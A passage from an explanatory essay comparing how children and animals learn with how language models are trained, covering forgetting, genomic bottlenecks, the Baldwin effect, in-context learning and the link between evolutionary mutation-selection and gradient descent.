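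Children give extra weight to demonstrations that an adult clearly intends for them, and to people who have proved reliable. BabyLM also tested teaching in 2025, when it let entrants use a larger model as a teacher. In the winning entry, a student model continued stories and the teacher scored each attempt for coherence, readability and creativity. The student averaged 54.4 on the language tests, slightly below GPT-2 trained on ordinary text, and Charpentier and colleagues concluded that this kind of teaching isn't yet as effective as plain pretraining.

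The way adults talk to children doesn't seem to help models either. Bazin and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia, and the models got the same BLiMP score. The evidence that it helps children is mixed. Studies of English learners suggest that speech addressed to the child matters more than speech the child overhears, but Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them. A score of a teacher's approval provides much less information than a parent does, so these experiments are evidence only against particular imitations of teaching.

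### What the learner starts with

Unlike an untrained network, an animal doesn't begin with random connections. Dupoux and colleagues argue that an animal's inherited structure and timetable of development make some things easier to learn than others. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky made a stronger claim about language. He argued that children must be born with constraints that rule out most grammars, because the sentences they hear are consistent with an endless number of them.

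Large language models produce fluent sentences without a built-in grammar, and some researchers think this refutes Chomsky's argument that children need one. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because the fluent models had vastly more data than a child, and models given only as much data as a child fail on the constructions that Chomsky's argument relies on. These failures don't prove the argument, since a better general-purpose learner might still succeed with that amount of data, but they do mean that the fluent models haven't refuted it.

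The BabyLM results show that a learner's starting design can help more than extra data. The organisers trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT on the same collections of text. Both models learn to predict the next word, but GPT-BERT also learns to fill in missing words, and its layers are arranged differently. The best GPT-BERT version trained on 10 million words averaged 57.3 on the language tests, while GPT-2 averaged 55.4 with 100 million. Neither design contains any rules of grammar. A child could benefit in the same general way from inheriting the brain's layout and the rules by which it changes, even though a genome is far too small to list the strength of each synapse.

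### Learning from a single event

Brains can also get more out of one experience. Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), the hippocampal mechanism described earlier, can tie a neuron to a place after a single visit. Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024) explain in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* that BTSP can recruit a previously silent neuron. When the animal next approaches the place, the strengthened inputs gradually raise the neuron's voltage until it fires.

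Unlike Hebb's rule, BTSP needs no repetition, and the inputs don't have to make the neuron fire. When experimenters used light to trigger BTSP in mice exploring a virtual environment, the neurons they activated came to represent the places where the mice were at the time. BTSP can also change which place a neuron represents by strengthening some inputs and weakening others.

The striatum, a region deeper in the brain that helps select actions, has a different mechanism. In *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning*, Piette, Hubert and colleagues (2026) put 56 mice one at a time in an arena with a piece of sticky tape on the floor. Each mouse got stuck and pulled the tape off. At first 71% of the mice touched the tape within 15 seconds. A day later only 29% did, and most of the mice made detours around it. Mice given non-sticky tape showed no such change. Less than five seconds of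 contact was often enough for a mouse to learn to avoid the tape, and other groups of mice still avoided it a month later.

Piette and colleagues found that connections from the cortex to the striatum had strengthened, mainly in mice whose contact was brief. This strengthening depends on endocannabinoids, chemicals made by the brain that act on the same receptors as cannabis. In slices of brain tissue, a few impulses can trigger it. When the researchers removed or blocked those receptors in the striatum, the mice no longer learned from one brief contact. Mice with longer contacts often learned without the strengthening, presumably in some other way.

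These mechanisms explain how an animal remembers an event, but they are far from explaining how a person learns grammar. A network can also learn from one example if the step is large enough. In the two-weight model from earlier, a learning rate of about 0.027 reaches the right answer in a single update. A large language model can also pick up a new word through in-context learning. The hard part is storing a new lesson in a network's weights without damaging what it has already learned.

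### Forgetting, and a fast store that teaches a slow one

Suppose a model estimates whether a bird can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has one weight for "is a bird" and one for "is light", and its score is the sum of the weights that apply. Both weights apply to a robin, but only the first applies to a penguin, which is heavy. Both weights start at zero, and the model trains on each animal until it gets that animal right.

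| After training on | "Bird" weight | "Light" weight | Robin (should be 1) | Penguin (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penguin again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Training on the penguin undoes half of what the model learned about the robin, because the two animals share a weight. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. A shared weight of 0 and a "light" weight of 1 would get both animals right, but training on the penguin doesn't raise the "light" weight. Alternating between the two animals raises it toward 1, and each round halves the remaining error for the robin.

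In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two memory stores, a theory called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records single events quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory doesn't disturb the others. The rest of the cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, so it can learn what many events have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus reactivates its recent memories, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time, mixed in with older material. In the bird example, replay would supply the "robin again" row without the learner having to see another robin.

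The theory fits what happens to people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to remember new events but often keep memories from long before the injury. It also fits the way the brain shuts off movement and incoming sensation during replay in sleep, as Dupoux and colleagues describe. The theory is likely but unproven, because the exact function of replay is still unknown. The sticky tape experiment complicates the theory, because it shows that fast learning that resists interference evidently isn't confined to the hippocampus. In that experiment, a fast, lasting memory depended on the striatum, and in one group it survived a month that included three other learning tasks known to depend on the same region.

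A brain may also be able to protect what it has learned by restricting changes to the cells that need them, whereas gradient descent can change every weight at each update. Etter describes a circuit in the cortex in which SOM neurons inhibit the dendrites of pyramidal cells. Signals of reward or attention can activate VIP neurons, which silence the SOM neurons and let the synapses on those dendrites change. Everyday experience also helps, because a child sees different animals mixed together rather than a year of robins followed by a year of penguins.

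Even so, brains lose abilities. Dupoux and colleagues cite studies in which six-month-old infants could tell monkey faces apart but nine-month-olds couldn't. In other studies they cite, babies became worse at distinguishing foreign speech sounds during their first year. These losses are gradual, and they occur as babies get better at perceiving the faces and sounds they encounter.

### Continual learning in 2026

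Engineers have borrowed the same ideas. The simplest method is to mix old examples into new training, which works if the developers still have the old data and the resources to process it again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both weights matter equally for the robin. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the penguin, training ends with weights of 0.25 and 0.5, which give 0.75 for the robin and 0.25 for the penguin. The model forgets less about the robin but also learns less about the penguin, and it misses the solution that would satisfy both.

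Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI models learn "essentially nothing" after release. When the world changes, people have to collect new data, choose a new training recipe and produce another version. This is fair for the weights of most released models, but it leaves out in-context learning and the newer methods mentioned earlier that write information from a session back into the weights. Merging separately trained specialist models, as the K2-Horizon team did, also avoids some interference. None of these methods produces a model that keeps learning for years as a person does.

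The three researchers propose an architecture with separate systems for learning by observation (A) and learning by action (B). A controller, System M, would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to decide when to explore, when to learn from others and when to replay stored experiences. Engineers now make such decisions by hand. The researchers suggest fixing the controller's rules in advance, as evolution may have done for animals. They report no experiments showing that a system built this way would need less data.

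### Would more data remove the differences?

If a difference disappears when a model gets more text, the amount of data was the cause. In-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, is a clear case. Charpentier and colleagues could not test BabyLM models this way because the ability doesn't develop reliably at that scale. They cite earlier work that found the mechanism behind it only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. World knowledge and much of grammar also improve with more text, and the largest models have plenty of both.

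Forgetting, by contrast, comes from the learning process, since the bird model doesn't recover what it learned about the robin however many penguins it sees. The difference in word learning seems to have the same cause. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found that children's vocabularies grow at an increasing rate as they hear more speech, as if each word made the next one easier to learn. Models showed no such acceleration, even when trained on speech to children.

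It is harder to say whether the learning process affects how well a model generalises once it has read trillions of words. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. From six runs on every question, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 right answers.

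The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 had to be right. That drop is smaller than independent errors would cause, since a model with a separate 97% chance on each answer would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on certain questions, some of which they get wrong every time.

The errors within each family tell us more about generalisation. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in that family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had an error on just one of the four questions. So the models mostly had the skill, but failed to apply it because of some detail in one variant. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

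About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. This seems to result from learning from text in which the familiar version appears repeatedly. But people can make similar mistakes. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

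People weren't more accurate overall, either. They scored 90.8% on the original question from each family, below the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of four people solved and chose questions that some model got wrong. People and models also tended to struggle with different kinds of questions. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Each person answered a question only once, so we can't tell from the exam whether people are more consistent than models. Testing that would require people to answer all four versions of a question four times each.

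## Does training correspond to evolution and in-context learning to a lifetime?

The comparisons so far have been between a child and a network that starts from random weights. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped the brain a child starts with, so these comparisons may overstate how much of its ability the child learned. Some researchers conclude that training a network should be compared to evolution instead, and a single session of in-context learning to a human lifetime.

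### Two dogs and millions of ancestors

Parascandolo (2021) makes this case in a short essay answering a common complaint about neural networks, that a two-year-old nephew needs to see only two dogs to recognise all others, while a network needs thousands. Parascandolo replies that the nephew "has seen millions of dogs through the eyes of his ancestors", since anyone slow to learn what a wolf looks like was unlikely to leave descendants. The fair comparison is therefore with a pretrained network, which also needs little data for a new task. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could often manage with a few examples in its input. Parascandolo claims only that evolution and pretraining play a similar role, distilling a lot of experience into an efficient learner, and calls them "almost as different as it gets" in how they work.

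Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* also maps training to evolution and in-context learning to a lifetime. It lists four differences between human learning and AI training that disappear under this mapping.

| Difference | If training is like a lifetime | If training is like evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Two phases | Networks train and then run with fixed weights, but people never stop learning | Evolution comes first, and a lifetime of learning follows |
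| Amount of data | A model reads far more than any person | Our ancestors also had a vast amount of experience |
| Speed | Training in a new skill takes a large dataset or a lot of trial and error | Evolution is slow too, while in-context learning can work from one explanation |
| Forgetting | Training on one skill can ruin another | Species also lose abilities as they adapt |

The phases match more closely than the table suggests. During pretraining, the weights stay fixed while a model processes a stretch of text, and change only afterwards. Each stretch is a little like a short lifetime inside a longer process. A model that picks up a character's name early in a story will predict the rest better, so the updates favour weights that learn well from context.

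The analogy is weaker for data. An ancestor's experience could reach the nephew's genome only by affecting who had children. Whether an animal survives to breed is a single yes or no, however many wolves it saw, so almost nothing it saw affected its descendants' genomes. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. Parascandolo also considers the objection that children quickly learn to recognise a smartphone, though none of their ancestors saw one, and replies that people can generalise beyond what their ancestors met and that designers make phones to suit human hands and eyes.

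In-context learning does avoid the kind of forgetting seen in the bird example. If a model's input describes both the robin and the penguin, the second description doesn't overwrite the first.

### Engineers in the place of evolution

In an older mapping, which Parascandolo also describes, researchers play the part of evolution by trying one network design after another and keeping what works, and each training run corresponds to a lifetime. Steven Byrnes defends a version of this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write for training and running a system, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers do evolution's job in this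 comparison, so it includes no separate evolutionary process.

Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits some kinds of algorithm better than others. An image classifier is extremely complicated but takes a fraction of a second to run, so a computer can test it millions of times while adjusting it. A learning algorithm uses a few simple principles but can take weeks to run. People should therefore be better than automated search at designing learning algorithms, and so far they have designed nearly all of these algorithms.

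He also argues that a system with fixed weights must solve the same problem twice. Suppose a person reads that demand usually falls as prices rise, but that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. The person works out how both can be true and builds on the answer, whether in a classroom or at work. Under Buckman's mapping, gradient descent has to do this during training, and a different algorithm inside the network has to do it again during use. Byrnes doubts that training would produce the second algorithm, because a model that already knows a subject gains little from being able to learn it. Evolution didn't face this problem because a genome is too small to hold the knowledge.

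This last argument is too strong for language models. However much knowledge a model has stored, it can still improve its predictions by learning from earlier text, such as what a novelist calls a character or what the variables in an unfamiliar program mean. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 was a partial exception, since gradient descent had given it both knowledge and some ability to work things out. Models with the same split between training and use have become far more capable since then. But he is right that people still design the outer learning algorithm. A language model therefore has three layers of improvement: the engineers' design work, the training run and the session. Most animals have only two, evolution and a lifetime, so both mappings can seem reasonable.

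Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He sees it as a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. But he thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal, because it comes from imitating documents that people wrote. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, an ability it didn't get by imitation.

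Patel objected that evolution supplies a method for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning and problem solving. He suspects that the facts are a hindrance, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". On this account, the comparison with evolution fits the machinery much better than the facts.

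### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, doesn't accept that language models learn from experience. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he describes learning as acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model learns from examples of what people wrote, and nobody supplies such examples once it is in use. Sutton says it has no goal, so nothing makes one reply better than another, and it doesn't change when a user's answer is unexpected. Patel replied that models do adjust within a session, for example by abandoning a failing approach to a maths problem and starting again. Sutton was not persuaded. He considers the next token an action the model takes, so predicting it is different from predicting how the world will respond.

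The programmer John Carmack similarly writes in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that a language model can "know everything without learning anything".

Sutton discussed the subject again in 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder of his company, Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interviewer suggested that assistants learn through memories and in-context learning. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." Javed added that new context changes a model's temporary state without updating the model.

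Part of this dispute is about the word "learning". In *A critique of pure learning*, Anthony Zador (2019) notes that neuroscientists and psychologists use it for a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, while neural network researchers use it for extracting structure from data and storing it in the weights. Neither in-context learning nor pretraining fully fits the first definition. In-context learning can come from experience, since a session may include a user's replies and the results of the model's own actions, but it doesn't last. Pretraining has lasting effects, but they come from other people's writing rather than the model's own experience.

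Sutton also makes factual claims. His claim that models have no goal describes pretraining better than the later reinforcement learning stage, which rewards some outcomes over others. When Patel raised training on maths problems, Sutton replied that maths is a special case, because the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He also plays down imitation in children, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that they give extra weight to deliberate demonstrations by adults.

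Sutton's proposed cure for forgetting has two parts. The network would learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. It would also keep adding new units with random weights and use backpropagation to test whether they are useful, which Sutton calls "generate and test". This introduces something like variation and selection within a single network's lifetime, where Buckman's mapping doesn't include them.

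### How much a genome can hold

If weights are the counterpart of a genome, we can compare how much each can store. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes, in the Karpathy interview, matches one byte per base pair.) A person inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information. The amount of information about the brain must be lower than this total, because the same genome also has to build the rest of the body.

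A weight in a language model typically takes 16 bits. *Lost in translation* cites a common estimate of 100 trillion bits for the brain, or one bit per synapse. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full wiring diagram of the cortex alone would take at least ten times that. The wiring diagram takes more bits because it has to record which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits.

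| | Size in bits | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 billion | 1 |
| Model with 32 billion weights | 512 billion | 85 |
| Model with a trillion weights | 16 trillion | 2,700 |
| Synapses of a brain, at one bit each | 100 trillion | 17,000 |
| Wiring diagram of the cortex | At least 1,000 trillion | 170,000 |

A trillion-weight model is thousands of times larger than the genome but only about six times smaller than the simplest estimate for the brain. Its weights are therefore closer in size to an adult's synapses than to DNA. Buckman concedes this in a footnote and suggests that developers may be storing more in weights than genes hold. A reader of the essay replied that weight counts are inflated, because standard layers connect every unit to every unit in the next layer and the part that matters is probably much smaller. Even if only two bits of each weight were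 useful, though, a trillion weights would still hold more than 300 times as much information as the genome.

The figures for brains are less certain. Byrnes points out that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information, so the number of synapses is a poor guide to what a brain knows. The limit on how much information the genome can hold is much more certain.

### The genomic bottleneck

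Zador argues that much animal behaviour must come from wiring that the genome controls, because many animals can do difficult things almost from birth. A colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt without being taught. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. But the genome is too small to describe the wiring connection by connection, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He concludes that the genome must contain rules for producing the wiring. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size.

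Zador thinks this limit may also be useful. A small genome can't record every detail of past environments, so what it does encode has to be fairly general. On their first trip out of the nest, for instance, rat pups form cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places. The tendency to map places this way is innate, but each animal has to learn its own map. Engineers limit models in a similar way through regularisation, which keeps a model simple so that it doesn't merely memorise its training data.

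Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues built an artificial version. They used a small network as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so a few thousand numbers can generate hundreds of thousands of weights. They trained the larger network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the larger network from the small one's output, and then repeated these steps.

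Their first test was recognising handwritten digits. The larger network had about 600,000 weights and reached 98% accuracy after ordinary training. A genome about 322 times smaller produced a network that scored 94% before it was trained on any digits, compared with 10% for random weights. A genome 1,038 times smaller produced one that scored 79%. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs used earlier to compare learning rules, 92-fold compression gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training.

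These networks started with higher scores but didn't learn faster. On CIFAR-10, they improved at the same rate as a network that had started with random weights and reached the same score. The digit network learned from pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. A network for reading house numbers did benefit when its first two layers came from a genome trained on the photographs, and it benefited more than when the researchers copied those layers directly. But using the genome for the last two layers made learning worse than no transfer. So compression can pass on both general visual features and features that suit only the old task.

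*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next. On both of its tasks, the compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones, although their weights had a much simpler structure. This supports the idea that a capable network doesn't need a long description. But in these experiments learned weights feed back into the genome, which can't happen in animals, so the results don't show that evolution follows similar rules.

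### How learning steers evolution

Evolution can favour good learners even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the standard demonstration in 1987. They imagined an animal with 20 connections, each either on or off, where only one combination of settings is useful. If genes fix every setting, about one animal in a million gets the right combination by luck, and an animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't build up the right combination gradually.

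Now suppose genes fix some of the settings and leave the others for the animal to find by trial and error. An animal with ten correct settings and ten open ones has only 1,024 combinations to try. Hinton and Nowlan gave each simulated animal 1,000 guesses and gave more offspring to those that succeeded sooner. An animal with more correct settings in its genes had fewer left to guess, so it tended to succeed sooner. Over the generations, correct inherited settings replaced many of the open ones, although no animal passed on anything it had learned.

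Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried something similar with neural networks. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent and chose parents according to how well the networks did after training. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. In one task, the networks learned facts such as "a canary can fly". A network needed 1,597 passes through the data to learn these facts without evolution, but only 148 after 4,000 generations.

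The evolved networks were no better at the task before training. In a second task, balancing a pole, they kept the pole up for about five of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than other untrained networks. But their choices of which way to push matched those of successful networks more often than chance would explain, so they had inherited something useful that their scores did not reflect.

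This is the reverse of the result from Shuvaev and colleagues, whose networks began with skill but learned no faster. The results probably differ because Shuvaev and colleagues selected genomes by the network's performance before training, while Midler and Pan Vazquez selected networks by their performance after it. Both teams used small networks, and Midler and Pan Vazquez tested theirs on the same task used to select them, so it is unclear how well the effect would carry over to new tasks.

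Pretraining selects for both stored knowledge and an ability to learn from context, because the loss counts a model's predictions at every point in a text. At the start, the model can rely only on what its weights already contain. Thousands of tokens later, it can also use what it has picked up from the text so far. We should therefore expect pretraining to produce both, which fits Karpathy's description of what it does.

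### Is in-context learning really learning?

The mapping works only if the process inside a session counts as learning. The clearest example of such learning comes from experiments on meta-reinforcement learning. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many short games, including some where it chose between two slot machines with unknown odds. The odds changed with each game, so the network couldn't memorise which machine was better. After training, the researchers froze the weights, but the network still tried both machines at the start of a game and then moved towards the one that paid more. Reinforcement learning had adjusted the weights slowly over many games, producing a network whose activity carried out a second, much faster form of reinforcement learning within each game.

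Language models use transformers, in which attention layers let the model compare each token with earlier ones and draw most on those that match. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can do the same arithmetic as a step of gradient descent. Suppose a rule multiplies each number by an unknown w. The input shows that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4, and the model has to predict what 3 gives.

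Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2, gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6. Simplified attention multiplies the new input by each earlier input to measure how well they match, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these numbers to weight the earlier answers:

0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6

The two calculations contain the same terms in a different order. The attention layer gets the answer without storing w or changing its own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this type and found that the trained weights were much like the ones in this construction. In the 2025 interview, Karpathy cited work of this kind when he suggested that in-context learning may run "a small gradient descent loop internally", though he stressed that nobody knows.

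There are reasons to doubt that large language models usually learn in context this way. Those small transformers were trained only on such problems, and they used a simpler form of attention than real models do. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning in a pretrained language model with actual gradient descent on the same examples. The two changed the model's outputs in different ways, and the order of the examples affected one more than the other. In the calculation above, order makes no difference because the terms are added together.

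Some in-context learning may also be closer to recall than to learning. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as a film review marked "positive" or "negative" regardless of its content. On many tasks, accuracy dropped only a little. It seemed that the models could already do the tasks, and the examples mainly showed them which kind to do. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models were better than small ones at following examples with swapped labels, so larger models can learn something from a prompt that contradicts their training.

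In-context learning therefore seems to range from triggering an existing skill to acquiring a new rule. Animals show the same range, so this is consistent with comparing in-context learning to a lifetime. A rat that smells fox urine for the first time avoids it because evolution built in that response, but the rat has to learn the layout of its burrow.

### Facts in the weights, and lessons that disappear

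Buckman's mapping fits the contents of the weights less well, because pretraining supplies both the kind of thing people inherit through evolution and the kind they learn in school. A model can name the capital of France as soon as a session begins. Byrnes holds that people start life with no knowledge of that kind, only instincts and a readiness to notice certain patterns. Genomes do carry some specific content, such as a rat's fear of foxes or the shape of a deer mouse's burrow, but nothing like the contents of an encyclopedia.

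A session is also much shorter than a lifetime. The larger K2-Horizon models described earlier can take in 512,000 tokens, or about 390,000 words, which a child hears in between twelve days and four months. When the session ends, the model returns to its starting state, much as what an animal has learned disappears when it dies. But an animal can build on what it learns for years, while a model without external storage can do so only within the length of its input.

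Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the contents of a session to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Patel quantifies the difference in the same interview. Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.07 bits of weight storage per token. During a session, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token it reads, 35 million times as much. This is why a model can answer questions about a chapter in its input much more reliably than about one that appeared only in its training data. Karpathy sees nothing in language models like the transfer into lasting memory that may happen when people sleep.

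Developers can supply such a step, although it works differently from anything in biology. Javed describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users and then updates its model in a batch. Thousands of separate sessions can thus change the weights that every later session starts from, which natural selection cannot do. Javed complains that the method is still too crude, because someone who wants to teach the model one particular thing has to compete with everyone else whose data went into the same update.

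## When do mutation and selection follow the gradient?

Parascandolo likens pretraining to evolution but thinks the two work in very different ways. Mutations are blind, while gradient descent calculates each change. But if the mutations are small enough, a network that changes by mutation and selection follows, on average, the same path as one trained by gradient descent. It needs far more trials, and the number of trials grows with the size of the network.

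### From random mutations to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied about the simplest evolutionary procedure possible, with one network and no population. At each step, a computer adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It then measures the loss again. If the loss has fallen, the computer keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability

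e^(−β × ΔU)

and otherwise goes back to the old weights. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule. The number β sets how strict it is: at zero the computer keeps every mutation, and at very high values it rejects almost every harmful one.

The two-weight model from earlier shows what this does on average. Its slopes were −12 for w₁ and −2 for w₂, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Take σ = 0.001 and β = 10, and suppose for now that a mutation can only raise or lower w₁ by exactly 0.001, with equal chances. Raising it lowers the loss by 0.012, so the computer always keeps that mutation. Lowering it raises the loss by 0.012, and the computer keeps that one with probability e^(−0.12), or about 0.887. The average change in w₁ is therefore

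½ × 0.001 − ½ × 0.887 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006

The same calculation for w₂ gives about 0.00001. The average changes are in the ratio of six to one, like the slopes, although nobody calculated a slope.

To get the general formula, replace the numbers with symbols. A harmful mutation of size σ raises the loss by σ times the size of the slope, and when β × ΔU is small, e^(−β × ΔU) is very close to 1 − β × ΔU. Putting this into the calculation above gives

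average change = −(βσ²/2) × slope

This is the rule for gradient descent, with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

The full procedure mutates all the weights at once and by varying amounts, but the same argument works. Every mutation has an equally likely opposite, and the harmful one of each pair loses a share β × ΔU of its chance of survival. If εᵢ is the random change to weight i, then

average change in weight i = −(β/2) × average of (εᵢ × ΔU)

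For small mutations, ΔU is the sum of each weight's random change multiplied by its slope. When ΔU is multiplied by εᵢ, the terms from the other weights cancel over many trials, because their changes are independent of εᵢ. That leaves εᵢ² times the slope for weight i, and the average of εᵢ² is σ². The formula is therefore the same for any number of weights.

A single run is much noisier than this average. The learning rate in the example is only 0.000005, so it takes about 2,000 mutations to match one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Over those mutations, w₁ drifts up by about 0.12 and w₂ by about 0.02, but each also accumulates random movement of about 0.045. Anyone watching one run would see w₁ rise but could easily miss the rise in w₂. Smaller mutations wouldn't help, because the network would need more of them. A stricter rule would help, as long as σ also shrinks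 enough to keep β × ΔU small.

The average of many runs follows gradient descent only while the runs stay close enough together that the loss has a similar slope at each. With a finite β, the network also never settles, and the chance of finding it at a given set of weights is proportional to e^(−β × loss).

Whitelam and colleagues treat separately the case in which the computer keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss. The average change is then

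−(σ/√(2π)) × slope ÷ length of the gradient

where the length of the gradient is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, or about 12.2 in the example. Dividing by it means that the network moves downhill at the same pace on steep and gentle slopes, because a yes-or-no test ignores how much better a mutation is. This stricter rule is also faster here. It raises w₁ by about 0.0004 per mutation, so it covers the same 0.12 in about 300 mutations, with less random movement along the way.

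Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Averaged over 1,000 mutating runs, each weight stayed close to its value under gradient descent. They got a similar match from 100 runs of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. With larger mutations, the network could still learn but no longer followed the gradient, and with even larger mutations it stopped learning.

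### Lande's equation

Biologists have an equation of the same form for traits such as height or beak depth. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande derived it in the 1970s, and Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, give the version for a single trait:

change in the average trait = genetic variance × selection gradient

The genetic variance here is the part of the variation between individuals that offspring reliably inherit. The selection gradient is the slope of the logarithm of the population's mean fitness, or the proportional rate at which mean fitness would rise as the average trait increased slightly.

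Suppose that beak depth in a population of finches has a variance of 1 mm², half of it inherited, and that each extra millimetre gives a bird 10% more surviving offspring than average. If we count each parent once for every surviving offspring, the parents' beaks are on average 0.1 mm deeper than the population's. Their young inherit half of that difference, so the population's average rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 mm in a generation. Without inherited variation the average wouldn't change, however strong the selection, just as a network with σ = 0 would never change.

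Genes that affect more than one trait can make a trait change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. For example, beak length might also have a genetic variance of 0.5, with selection of −0.02 on it. If the genes for deep beaks tend to make beaks longer, with a covariance of 0.4, and selection on depth is 0.1, the average length changes by 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.03 mm, so beaks get longer even though selection favours shorter ones.

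Mallard, Afonso and colleagues (2023), in *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, observed this in a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They moved three populations from low to high salt over 35 generations and kept them there for another 15, measuring the worms' body size and six aspects of their movement. Selection measured in the ancestors predicted the overall direction in which the traits evolved, but some individual traits evolved in the opposite direction. In the ancestral population, 76% of the inherited variation lay along a single combination of traits, and selection favoured a somewhat different combination. The prediction held up even though the theory behind it assumes sexual reproduction and most of the worms were fertilising themselves by the end.

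In the network result also, if some weights mutate more than others, each weight gets its own learning rate, in proportion to the variance of its mutations. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows the same pattern in Lande's equation, ordinary gradient descent and several faster methods, which all multiply a slope by something that rescales the step in each direction. In evolution the population's variation does the rescaling, while in machine learning an engineer chooses how to do it. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up any such change, "not an empirical hypothesis". Because the form fits so many processes, it is weak evidence that any two of them are alike, and the assumptions behind each result matter more.

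| | One mutating network | Lande's equation |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Each weight, averaged over many runs | The population's average for each trait |
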